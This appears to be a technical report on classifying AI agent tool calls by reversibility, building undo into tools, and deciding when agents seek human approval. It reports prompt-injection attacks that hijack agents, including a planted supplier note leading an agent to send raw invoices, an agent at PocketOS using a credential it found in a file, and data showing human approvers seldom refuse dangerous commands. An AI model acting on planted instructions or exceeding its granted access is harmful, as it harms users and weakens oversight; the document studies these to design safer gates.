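| Class | What someone can do afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo within the declared boundary | Run the call |
| R1, restorable | Restore the prior state exactly | Run the call, then notify someone |
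| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recover only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing that recalls or makes up for the effect | Never run without explicit permission |

R1 applies only if the prior state was fully recorded, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. R3 also includes every change to access, credentials, availability or physical objects.

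The office agent's `send_email` is R4 when the recipient is an outsider, because intended delivery counts as disclosure even if someone can delete the message. `add_to_group` is R3 even if it is easy to remove Priya again. `delete_file` could be R1 or R4, depending on the drive. The classes describe only calls that work as requested, so an R1 label gives no assurance about a call that stops halfway.

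Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft a registry that assigns a reversibility class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the most severe class. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are in R4 and fewer than one in six are restorable. R4 makes up 21% of all the tools, far more than the 0.8% of agents' calls that Anthropic estimated to be irreversible. One reason for the difference is that each tool's class reflects the broadest effect it can have, while most calls do less.

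Rules about the arguments can lower the class of a call, for example when a file-editing tool only previews an edit. Waghmare and Sufi checked 58 such rules on 40 tools, and all 738 checks gave the expected class. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software applies the rules as written. Only nine small trials tested whether the rules are true. Two previews left a file unchanged, three queries left a database unchanged, and four real edits changed a file that the researchers then restored from a copy.

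### Comparing one set of labels with another

To compare the registry with MCP's hints, Waghmare and Sufi translated each combination of hints into a class. Read-only tools become R0. Other tools become R4 if they may reach outside parties. The rest become R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they aren't. No combination becomes R2, because the hints can't express compensation. The researchers found comparable hints for 481 tools, and the translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of them.

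Sufi also reviewed 150 of the tools with AI assistance and left two Stripe tools unrated for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry for 75 of the other 148.

| Class in the registry | Translated hints match | Reviewer matches |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| All | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

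Agreement is high for tools that change nothing and for tools whose effects nobody can reverse, but poor for the tools in between. The reviewer put 30 of the 31 "restorable" tools in a more severe class. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the disagreements partly to different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. A tool's description rarely contains either fact, so whoever labels the tool has to guess.

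Neither comparison gives an error rate, because nobody had established the right answers. The registry is a draft, and the hints were never intended to describe recovery. The result for hints also depends heavily on the translation. In 81 of the 118 disagreements, the translation gave R4 and the registry gave a milder label, so a less severe rule for tools that reach outside parties would have given a different total.

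The reviewer's result has other problems. Sufi is one of the study's two authors, and approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. At least one suggestion wrongly put a browser search tool in R0, although the tool has an option that writes the results to a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, although these are 9% of the total. If each class counted in proportion to its size, the same ratings would match about 74% of the registry instead of 51%.

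The disagreements would still matter to a gate. If it asked about every tool labelled R2 or higher, switching from the registry to the hints would change its decision for 61 tools. It would stop asking about 20 and start asking about 41.

Other researchers have compared models' labels with those of several people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), three people independently labelled 120 tools from their names, descriptions and argument schemas, and agreed closely with one another. A language model matched their consensus on the main kind of action for 95.8% of the tools, on the sensitivity of the data for 85.7%, and on whether the tool reached outside parties for 86.6%. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, reports 81% agreement between 14 people and a model on the tools' direct impact, which separates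 perception and reasoning from other uses. These comparisons are useful checks of how well a model reads a description, but a wrong description can mislead both models and people.

Yao and colleagues asked two people to check a sample of 60 of their tools, this time with the code available to the models. The two people were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and the models' labels matched their judgment on 51 of those. In all five disagreements, the models had applied the destructive label to an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. A gate that relied on these labels would have led to unnecessary questions rather than let dangerous calls through, but five cases are too few to establish a general tendency.

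### File edits, with and without later changes

Waghmare and Sufi then made real changes to files, a Git repository, a database and browser tabs, and tried to undo them. They used small artificial examples, chosen to test particular claims in the registry. Such tests can show that a claim is false in at least one state, which is enough to test Zhai and colleagues' assumption that an action has a fixed class known before the agent starts. The results can't be used to estimate how often undo works in an office.

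In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, someone else sometimes edited it afterward, and then one of three methods was used to try to undo the agent's edit.

| After the agent's edit | Write back the saved copy | Write it back only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Their edit is lost | Undo declined | Only the agent's edit is removed |
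| Someone edits the same line | Their edit is lost | Undo declined | Undo declined |

The results were the same for all four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. They show that reversibility depends on *h*, what others have done since the call. The agent's call is identical in every row, but only in the first row can someone undo it just by putting the old file back.

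Writing back the saved copy always reproduced the starting file exactly, so a test that compared only the start and the end would have counted it as a complete success and missed the loss of dependent work. Merging did better because it removed the agent's change and kept the other person's, but it couldn't resolve cases where both had changed the same line.

In a fourth scenario, the software couldn't save a copy before the edit, so the call's class went from R1 to R4 and the software withheld the edit. Here the class depends on the state *s*, which includes whether a saved copy exists. The labelling software only checks for confirmation that there is one. Waghmare and Sufi supplied the copies and the three undo methods themselves, and a company that wanted the R1 label would have to do the same. They also made the edits one after another, so they didn't test what happens if someone saves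 the file during the undo.

### Git commits and database tables

Waghmare and Sufi ran six unmodified MCP tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program, in 16 scenarios, with two examples of each. Repeating all the runs gave identical results.

The registry puts Git's commit tool in R1 because a documented command, the soft reset, can undo a commit. How much the reset restored depended entirely on the repository's state before the commit. After an ordinary commit, it restored everything the researchers measured. When a merge had been pending, it restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not the three markers Git uses to keep track of the merge. The next commit would then no longer record that two versions had been joined.

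The same undo went wrong in another way when a colleague committed after the agent. Going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Git's history was intact and the agent was allowed to change it, but "go back one" now referred to the colleague's commit. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this by blocking the undo.

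Git's reset tool, which removes changes from the set staged for the next commit, is classed as R3. If the agent had staged the whole file before the reset, adding the file again restored the earlier state exactly, so R3 is too severe. If only some of the file's changes had been staged, adding the file again staged all of them, so R3 is reasonable.

In SQLite, the tool that creates tables is in R2. Deleting a newly created ordinary table restored the database. But if the agent had asked for a table that numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also created an internal bookkeeping table, which remained empty in the database after the deletion. Whether the call adds this extra table depends on the arguments, *a*, and on the state, since a database that already had an automatically numbered table would already contain the bookkeeping table. The leftover table is harmless for most purposes, so R2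 seems a fair label.

The larger danger was that deleting the new table also erased any row someone had added to it. The database then matched its starting state exactly, but that person's data was gone. A check for rows added later blocked the deletion and kept the data.

The tool that changes rows in SQLite is in R4, the most severe class, because it commits each change before it replies and leaves nothing to roll back. But in the tests, someone who had recorded the old value could restore it, even after a colleague had changed a different row. If the colleague had changed the same row, the undo did not change that row. The R4 label is correct only if nobody saved the old value, so this is another case where the class depends on a saved prior state.

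### Closed tabs and clicked buttons

Closing a browser tab can destroy an unfinished application or a long message. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into five kinds of web form, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. The table gives the results of the browser's own command for reopening a closed tab.

| How the page keeps the draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Nothing |
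| Plain text box, saved for this tab only | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, saved on the computer at every change | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, saved on the computer after the first edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing |

What can be recovered depends as much on how someone returns to the page as on the form. When someone opened the page's address afresh, all three browsers restored only what the page had saved on the computer. Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile had the same effect for the plain text boxes, and starting with a new profile recovered nothing.

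This shows that reversibility depends on the state, including where the page stored the draft, and on the principal *p*. A person at the keyboard may be able to reopen the tab, while an agent whose only tool opens web addresses cannot. No single class is right for all five forms. The registry puts closing a tab in R3, and the reviewer put closing the browser in R4, yet one command fully restored several of these drafts.

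The tests don't show that Safari itself is worse at recovery. Waghmare and Sufi controlled it through its ordinary desktop interface, used automation for the other two browsers, and tried only two drafts in each condition. They also didn't test sites that save drafts on a server, as many do.

A tool that clicks on web pages is harder still to label, because its effect depends on the button. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao et al., 2025), trained annotators labeled 4,939 actions on 193 websites. They judged each action on its page, and if they weren't sure what it would do, they could carry it out and revise the label. Roughly 1,100 actions were high-risk, meaning their consequences were significant or irreversible, such as posting a public review. About 2,300 had minor, reversible effects, such as adding an item to a cart, and about 1,600 were safe. An agent could perform many actions from all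 three groups with the same click tool.

The leading models of mid-2025 classified fewer than 60% of the actions correctly and recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. Training a small model on the data raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and its recognition of high-risk actions from 20% to 76%. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the mistakes are still instructive. Models often marked a "Checkout" button as high-risk when it only opened the next page, and treated filling in a passport application as if it were submitting it. In both cases the words on the page suggested a consequence that only a later click could have, and labelling a tool from its name can lead to the same mistake.

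### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also asked whether their classes would help a gate. In recordings of 2,158 runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they counted the calls for which different gates would have required approval. The recordings came from AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can take over an agent, and τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Of the runs, 1,209 involved no attacker.

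The planted instructions succeeded in 47 of the other 949 runs. The researchers could connect 29 of these attacks with a particular call.

| Gate | Attack calls stopped, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Asks about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Uses the classes and tracks what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treats web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

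The gate based on the classes stopped 11 more attack calls than the simple write rule, with only nine more requests. All 11 were in simulated tasks in the Slack messaging service. The gate stopped them because it treats a visit to an unapproved web address as a possible disclosure once the agent has read any data, since an agent can put private information into the address it requests. Without this treatment, the gate stopped the same number of attack calls as the write rule.

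The improvement therefore came from recognising that a "read" can send information out, not from distinguishing more finely between kinds of undo. This is still useful, because a gate that let every read-only tool run freely would miss these calls. But a simpler gate that required confirmation for writes and for web visits after a read might have done just as well.

The classes didn't reduce the number of approval requests either. Both gates averaged about 1.57 requests per ordinary run. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, 119 would have needed no approval under the classes and 118 under the write rule. Saving a copy before each suitable file change would have removed one request from the ordinary runs and 14 from the runs with planted instructions.

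A perfect score on 29 calls is weaker evidence than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi left out the 18 successful attacks that they couldn't connect with a single call, so we don't know how the gate would have handled those. The recorded agents also used 106 test functions that aren't in the registry, and the researchers had to assign classes to most of them by hand. The recordings couldn't show whether a user would have refused a call, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. A newer model would make different calls and might resist more of the planted instructions.

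Kang and colleagues ran agents with a gate, using six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench. The gate improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. It raised the airline scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most retail scores fell.

A further test makes it doubtful that the labels caused the airline gains. Kang and colleagues removed every kind of label except exact inverses. The airline tools had no exact inverses, so the gate blocked nearly every change. This worked about as well as using the full set of labels: the score of the one model they tested rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set, a difference well within the margin of error.

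In retail, the gate blocked 150 of one model's calls to the tool for returning delivered goods, because the tool was labeled as having an irreversible outside effect. Customers often have good reasons to return things. That model's average retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues didn't check whether their labels were correct, and their logs don't show how many of the 1,745 blocked calls would have done harm.

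## Building tools so that undo is guaranteed

A developer can also choose the label first and then build the tool so that every call matches it. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes software that coordinates several agents on the same live systems, takes this approach because it is often too late to write an undo after the call. Once an agent has dropped a database, the system no longer contains the rows an undo would need to restore. Anyone who adds a tool to CoAgent must either write its undo in advance or declare that it has none.

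### Saving the prior state

A CoAgent tool has three parts. For the office agent's `delete_file`, they would work like this:

1. `prepare` copies the file into a temporary folder.
2. `exec` deletes the file.
3. `reverse` puts the copy back.

Saving a copy of the current state before every call lets the tool undo any overwrite or deletion. But it also means making copies for the many calls that nobody will want to undo, which is impractical for a large database. Colombo and Pace describe an alternative that needs less storage: log the actions and reverse them later. This works only if someone knows how to reverse each action. The entry "added 20 to the balance" contains enough information to do that, but "deleted the contract" doesn't, because it leaves out what the contract said.

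The tool must not run `exec` unless `prepare` has succeeded. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a programming agent with a one-command undo for file changes. If OpenDev can't write to its log on disk, it notes the failure and carries on, relying on a list in memory. That is reasonable when undo is a convenience, but a tool that guarantees undo would have to stop the edit. OpenDev's undo list also covers only changes made through its own file tools, so OpenDev takes a separate snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files.

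A snapshot can omit things too. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes software for rewinding an agent's work, lists what its snapshots miss. They don't restore empty folders or most file permissions, and they can't reverse a network request or a call to an outside service. They also don't restore a Git repository's history if the repository is the agent's whole workspace, which was true of 2 of the 82 test tasks. This list is more useful than the word "reversible" because a user can check whether any gap matters for the task.

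Saving too much causes a different problem, because restoring it can erase later changes. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports 300 tests in which one change to an agent's supporting software was followed by a second, legitimate one, and the undo had to remove only the first. Restoring a full snapshot erased the second change every time. Snapshots limited to what the first change had affected did best, provided that the earlier values were known and could be put back directly. Likewise, in the file experiments, writing back a whole saved file erased a colleague's edits.

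The saved copy must also last until the user finds the mistake. CoAgent clears its temporary folder when the agent's session commits, so a user who finds it later has nothing to restore.

### Trash folders and old versions

A tool can make deletion reversible without copying the file first if it only marks the file as deleted. In Google Drive, a program moves a file to the trash by setting its `trashed` field to true and restores it by setting the field to false. According to Google's developer guide, Drive automatically deletes trashed files after 30 days. Until then, they take up storage.

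The same programming interface has a `delete` function, which skips the trash, and an `emptyTrash` function, which permanently deletes everything in it. To guarantee undo, a developer has to leave both out of the agent's tools. The agent also must not have access to credentials that would let it call either function another way, as the agent at PocketOS did with a token it found in a file.

Keeping versions protects against overwriting as well as deletion. AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* explains how this works in S3, Amazon's cloud file storage service. With versioning on, an overwrite adds a new version and keeps the old one. A deletion adds a "delete marker", which hides the file without erasing it, and removing the marker brings the file back.

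Versioning is off by default, and the bucket's owner can suspend it at any time, so a tool that depends on it should check the setting before each deletion. Versioning can also be expensive, because AWS charges for every version as a whole file, however small the change. A program that overwrites a 5 MB spreadsheet every minute creates 10,080 versions in a week, and the company would pay to store about 50 GB.

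AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* recommends keeping fewer than 100,000 versions of any one file, a limit this program would reach in about ten weeks. At millions of versions, S3 starts to slow requests. The usual remedy is a rule that deletes old versions after, say, 30 days, but then changes can be undone only within that period.

Removing a delete marker takes the same kind of request as permanently deleting a version, so an agent that can undo deletions this way can also make them permanent. Letting the agent read old versions and save one as the newest is safer, because it restores the contents without giving the agent the ability to permanently delete versions.

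### One undo for each tool

Undoing a call to a general `write_file` tool means deleting the file if the call created it, or restoring the old contents if the call overwrote it. Splitting the tool into one that only creates files and one that only overwrites them gives each a single undo. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* explains how S3 supports this by letting a program attach conditions to a request. The condition can be that no file with that name exists, or that the file still has a particular tag, a short string that changes whenever the contents do.

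| Narrow tool | Runs only if | Undo | Undo runs only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | No file has this name | Delete the new file | The file still has the tag it had after the call |
| Replace | The file has the tag the agent last saw | Write back the saved contents | The file still has the tag it had after the call |
| Delete | The file has the tag the agent last saw | Create the file from the saved contents | No file has this name |

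The conditions in the last column protect dependent work. If a colleague has edited the new file, its tag has changed and the undo stops. S3 only recently added the condition needed to undo "create", in the release described in AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025).

S3 checks the condition as part of the write. If an agent checked first and wrote afterwards, someone else could save the file in between. If two agents try to create the same file at once, the first to finish succeeds and the other gets an error.

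The company can also stop an agent from avoiding the conditions. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024) describes bucket policies that reject any write without a condition. As long as nobody changes the policy, the storage service enforces the narrow tools' conditions even if the agent bypasses those tools.

In a bucket with versioning, S3 treats a file hidden by a delete marker as absent, so "create" succeeds even though older versions exist under the same name. Undoing the call hides the name again, which restores the current files exactly. But an extra version and another delete marker remain in the history, where someone auditing it will find them.

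With narrow tools, more of the agent's calls will fail on a busy drive because someone else has already changed the file. The tools also guarantee only that an undo will either restore the earlier state or change nothing and report a conflict, so a person may still have to merge two versions by hand. These drawbacks are worth accepting for most offices, since a refused undo is far easier to deal with than a colleague's missing work.

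### Delays and holds

A message can't be recalled once someone has read it, but a tool can delay sending it. A `send_email` tool that supports undo would put the message in an outbox, return a deadline for cancelling, and send the message when the deadline passes. Cancelling before then restores the earlier state exactly, because nobody outside the company has seen anything. Gmail delays sending by at most 30 seconds, so a company that wanted half an hour would need its own outbox.

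A half-hour delay is too long for some messages. A warning that a meeting has moved to 2:00 is useless if it arrives at 2:10. The company could add a `send_now` tool with the label "no remedy", but an agent trying to finish quickly might use it for every message.

Other systems release a message when a condition is met instead of after a fixed time. CoAgent holds mail and payments until every agent ahead of the sender in a fixed order has finished. *Cordon* (2026) proposes releasing outside effects only after checking the whole task against the user's current intent, the agent's authority, and company policy. It offers true rollback only for local state and leaves effects that have already left the system to compensation or audit. Any such delay only postpones disclosure, so the tool's label has to change from "exact restoration" to "no remedy" on release.

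For payments, the equivalent is a hold, which the business later captures or cancels. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a research agenda for systems that agents use, recommends this pattern, called "try-confirm-cancel", for writes in general. A write is tentative until the caller confirms it. The agenda doesn't settle how long a service should keep tentative writes. Agents' tasks can run for hours, so a short limit would cancel legitimate work.

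The length of a hold varies too much between cards for a developer to put one number in a label. But Stripe returns a `capture_before` time with each card charge, so the label can refer to that field with the wording "cancel before the time this call returns", which is exact and the same for every call.

Some holds take money from the customer before the business captures the payment. With Afterpay, which lets customers pay in instalments, the customer pays the first instalment when the business places the hold and gets it back if the business never captures the payment. Stripe is also testing a setting that captures card payments automatically about six hours before the hold expires. This prevents lost sales, but it also means that a mistaken hold that nobody notices becomes a payment instead of expiring.

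### Working on a copy

An agent can also work on a private copy, which someone checks before merging it into the original. Until the merge, deleting the copy undoes everything. Programmers have long worked this way with Git branches. *Tracking State Footprints* describes low-overhead copying and merging as the most important thing that outside services could offer agents.

This can fail when changes are merged. Software can detect that two people have changed the same line, but some conflicts involve no shared line. In an example from the same agenda, one agent finds that nothing in a program uses a certain definition and removes it, while another agent, working on its own copy, adds code that uses it. The two edits are in different files, so they merge cleanly, but the merged program breaks. Tests run after the merge might catch this, but an office's files seldom have tests. Once other people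 have built on the merged version, undoing the merge is as hard as undoing any other write.

Some systems can't be copied. CoAgent's example is a cluster of servers running a live service at a single address. A copy of the cluster would have no customers, and it's unclear what merging it back would mean. *Planarian* (2026) therefore takes snapshots of the agent's local files and processes, which it can restore or split into parallel branches, and records a compensating action after each change to a remote service.

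### When compensation is all there is

For a tool that allows only compensation, the developer has to choose an action that makes up for the call. Colombo and Pace recommend compensation when the failure of one step means that earlier steps need reversing, and each step has a clear counterpart. They contrast it with reparation, which fixes the problem and continues as if the step had succeeded. If a bookshop has only some of the books in an order, it does better to send those now and the rest later than to reverse the whole sale. A customer who receives an invoice with the wrong total needs a corrected invoice, so a tool that could only withdraw the first one would help little.

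A compensation works from the record of one call, so the tool's label can describe only what kind of compensation it is. A developer also can't list every consequence that will survive. Trofimov and Novikov call it "phantom compensation" when software compensates for an effect but something outside the software that depended on that effect remains. For example, an agent may cancel a hotel booking after the traveller has bought theatre tickets nearby. The software didn't make that purchase and has no record of it.

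The software can at least report which effects it undid. Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues, marks each effect of an abandoned task as "clean" if its compensation succeeded and "leaked" if an irreversible effect had already gone out. It marks effects as "unresolved" if their compensation failed, left a cost or didn't exist. A person can then deal with the leaked and unresolved effects first.

### What a true label contains

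Waghmare and Sufi argue that a claim about recovery should be falsifiable. They want a record to identify the affected state, the principal's authority, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which that action works. For a gate or a user, the label also needs to state how long recovery is possible, what it leaves behind and what happens to other people's changes.

The table fills in such a label for a tool called `trash_file`, used by an agent with the file owner's access to Google Drive.

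| The label states | Entry for `trash_file` |
|---|---|
| State covered | The file and its contents, but not what people did because they thought it was gone |
| Undo action | Set `trashed` to false on the same file |
| Who may perform it | The file's owner, or an agent with the owner's access |
| Window | 30 days from the call, or until someone empties the trash or permanently deletes the file |
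| Residue | No change to the file, but any activity records of the two actions remain |
| If others have changed the result | Restoring the file overwrites nobody's work. If a colleague has made a replacement, the drive will contain both |

This label is static because it is the same for every call, but the tool has to keep it true. Files on a shared drive belong to the drive rather than a person, so whether a user can restore them depends on their role. Drive provides fields called `canTrash` and `canUntrash` for each file and user, and the tool can refuse to run unless both are true. Drive reports the time a file was trashed only if the file is on a shared drive. For a person's own files, the tool should record the time itself and return a "restore by" date.

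*Tracking State Footprints* also proposes that services declare whether each operation is reversible and name its inverse, and it describes MCP's annotations as an early step towards this. These declarations would fill in the undo action but leave the other five rows empty, and for `trash_file` those rows cover most of the ways an undo can fail.

### Changes in retention

A label can become false without anyone changing the tool. In 2020 Google told its customers' account administrators that Drive would begin deleting trashed files automatically after 30 days, according to a copy of the notice in Telkom University's *Google Drive trash items will be automatically deleted after 30 days*. Any label that described files as staying in the trash until someone emptied it became wrong on 13 October of that year. The developer of a separate tool for Drive could easily have missed the change, because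 Google had announced it to those administrators.

Documentation can also be unclear about how long a window lasts. One Google help page says owners may be able to recover a file permanently deleted within the last 25 days. Google's page on deleting files says only that recovery may be possible, and gives no time limit. A developer shouldn't add the 25 days to the window in a label, because neither page guarantees recovery.

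A developer can protect against changes in retention by putting a date on the label and testing it. A small program could put a test file in the trash every day and restore each one 29 days later. If a restore failed, the company would learn that its label was wrong before it needed to restore a real file.

### Deletions that have to be final

Sometimes the law requires a deletion that nobody can undo. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. The right has exceptions, such as for records that the law requires the organisation to keep.

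Most techniques that make undo possible keep a copy, so they conflict with this right. The regulation generally gives an organisation one month to tell the person what it has done about a request. A file that the agent moves to the trash on the day the request arrives stays recoverable for almost all of that month, and a company that left it there only for its own convenience might struggle to show that the delay wasn't undue.

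In an S3 bucket with versioning, an ordinary delete request succeeds but leaves every old version in place. An agent could truthfully report that the request succeeded, and the company could then wrongly tell a former customer that the data was gone. To erase the file, someone has to delete each version by its identifier or set a rule that does so. If the company has protected the file with S3's Object Lock, S3 won't delete those versions until the retention period and any legal hold have ended.

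The data may also be in the agent's own records, including the copies it saved for undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no work that fully specifies how a deletion should spread to the summaries, search indexes and later actions that drew on the deleted entry, with proof that nothing remains. Until someone solves this, a company has to keep a list of the places where its tools save copies, and it helps if those copies expire quickly.

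The company can meet both needs with two tools. `trash_file` would handle everyday tidying, and `erase_file` would remove the file, its versions and its saved copies. The correct label for `erase_file` is "no remedy", and it would be a fault if anyone could undo a call to it. The label also has to list the copies the tool erases and the date by which the last backup will expire, because the erasure isn't complete until then.

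Some systems avoid the wait by encrypting each person's data with a separate key. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups, unless someone has saved an unencrypted one. But losing a key by accident has the same effect, so the company has to back up its keys, and to erase someone's data it must also destroy every backup of that person's key.

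## Deciding which calls need approval

Whether a call needs approval depends on whether it can be undone, but also on how likely it is to be wrong, how much damage it could do, and whether the person asked to approve it would notice a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, repeats the common advice that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, "always warrant approval", while reversible ones generally don't. An approval gate based on this advice needs only a label for each tool. But an email inviting a colleague to lunch is irreversible too, and hardly anyone would want to approve every one.

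### A rule for when to ask

The decision depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the call is a mistake
- *q*, the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake
- *r*, the chance that undo succeeds in time
- *k*, the cost of undoing the call
- *L*, the loss if the mistake stands
- *c*, the cost of asking

If a mistaken call runs, either someone undoes it at cost *k* or the company suffers the loss *L*. On average, a mistake costs

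*H* = *rk* + (1 − *r*)*L*

Running the call without asking has an expected cost of *pH*. Asking costs *c*, plus *p*(1 − *q*)*H* for the mistakes that the reviewer misses. Asking is therefore cheaper when

*pq*[*rk* + (1 − *r*)*L*] > *c*

Suppose 2% of an agent's calls are mistakes, a reviewer catches 70% of those mistakes, and each approval request costs €5. Undoing a deletion costs €200, and losing the data for good costs €50,000.

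| Call | Average cost of a mistake, *H* | Value of asking, *pqH* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, undo works 99% of the time | €698 | €9.80 | Yes |
| Deletion, undo works 99.9% of the time | €250 | €3.50 | No |
| Irreversible email, loss of €100 | €100 | €1.40 | No |

A gate that required approval only for irreversible calls would hold the email and let both deletions run. The only correct decision of the three would be to allow the deletion with the more reliable undo.

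For these deletions, asking for approval is worthwhile if undo fails more than about once in 317 attempts. To be 95% confident that its undo was at least that reliable, a company would need about 950 successful test restores in a row. Those tests would still overstate *r*, because the person running them already knows that the file is missing. If people take ten days on average to notice a wrong deletion, a 30-day trash folder saves only about 95% of the files, and the value of asking is about €38.

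Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Shall We Approve?* how far *r* can fall when undoing harm depends on the agent noticing it. They gave a coding agent 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking program secretly deleted or overwrote a file. In one setup, the agent saw a summary of the changes after each command and could always reverse them. It reversed something in 66 runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

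*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) discussed the trade-off between acting and asking, using a program that scheduled meetings. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves a similar result for language models. If a person who takes over always gets the answer right, the model should hand over whenever its chance of error exceeds the loss from handing over divided by the loss from an error. The rule above also accounts for an unreliable reviewer and an unreliable undo. Under this rule, the agent should ask before the deletion with the 99% undo when *p* is above about 1%.

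That threshold is hard to express in a tool's label because *p* is a property of the agent, not the tool. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) illustrates this with two robots that face the same fault. The one that diagnoses its faults correctly 40% of the time should ask for help, and the one that does so 80% of the time should act. Likewise, a company that replaces its agent with a better model may need fewer approvals for the same tools.

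### What the rule leaves out

Whoever sets *L* decides whose losses count. A company might value a misdirected email at €100 because an apology and some staff time would cost that much. But if the email reveals an employee's illness, the employee may lose much more and probably had no say in the figure. Counting another €1,000 for the employee raises the value of asking from €1.40 to €15.40, so the gate should require approval. The rule also uses average losses, so it gives no extra weight to a small chance of ruin. A business that could not survive losing its database should require approval more often than the rule implies.

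Reviewers also refuse good calls. If they refuse a share *f* of them, and each refusal costs *b* in delay or lost work, asking costs a further (1 − *p*)*fb*. With *f* at 10% and *b* at €50, this adds €4.90 to the €5 for the question. The total of €9.90 is slightly more than asking about the deletion with the 99% undo would save.

The rule compares running a call with asking for approval, but a gate can also block the call. In a lecture on Horvitz's analysis, Mutlu lists three options for software: act, ask or do nothing. Without a reviewer, the same deletion has an expected cost of about €14. If tidying the folder is worth less than that to the company, the agent should leave the folder alone.

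Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information before it asks. In one example, the agent asks immediately when the penalty for asking is 1.5 units, but only after six failed searches when the penalty is 60. An agent that can check for a backup in a second should do that before interrupting anyone.

Calls also affect one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar cost model in which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If errors didn't spread, the lowest-cost policy would be to review either everything or nothing. Because they do, reviewing some actions can be best even when a single error costs less than a review. In one example, the harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

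A call can also look harmless until someone compares it with earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable. A reviewer who sees only the final call has little chance of catching the mistake, so *q* depends on what the request shows.

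### When people stop reading

Hossain and colleagues measured this effect with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
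| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

These results put *q* between 0.45 and 0.76, so the 0.7 in the example requires a well-designed request. The gap between the last two designs may be due to chance, but the improvement from the barest request to the fullest ones is large. The reading times also help estimate *c*. At €60 an hour, 33 seconds of reading costs 55 cents, so most of a €5 figure comes from interruption and waiting. If reading time were the only cost, it would be worth asking for approval even for the €100 email.

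Volunteers who see a bad request half the time have good reason to pay attention, but users of real agents see far fewer bad requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may be reading the plans more closely, or they may just want something different.

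Anthropic then tested directly whether people pay attention to permission requests. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A model that reviews commands in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than most users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting the model as a product, but the gap is still very large.

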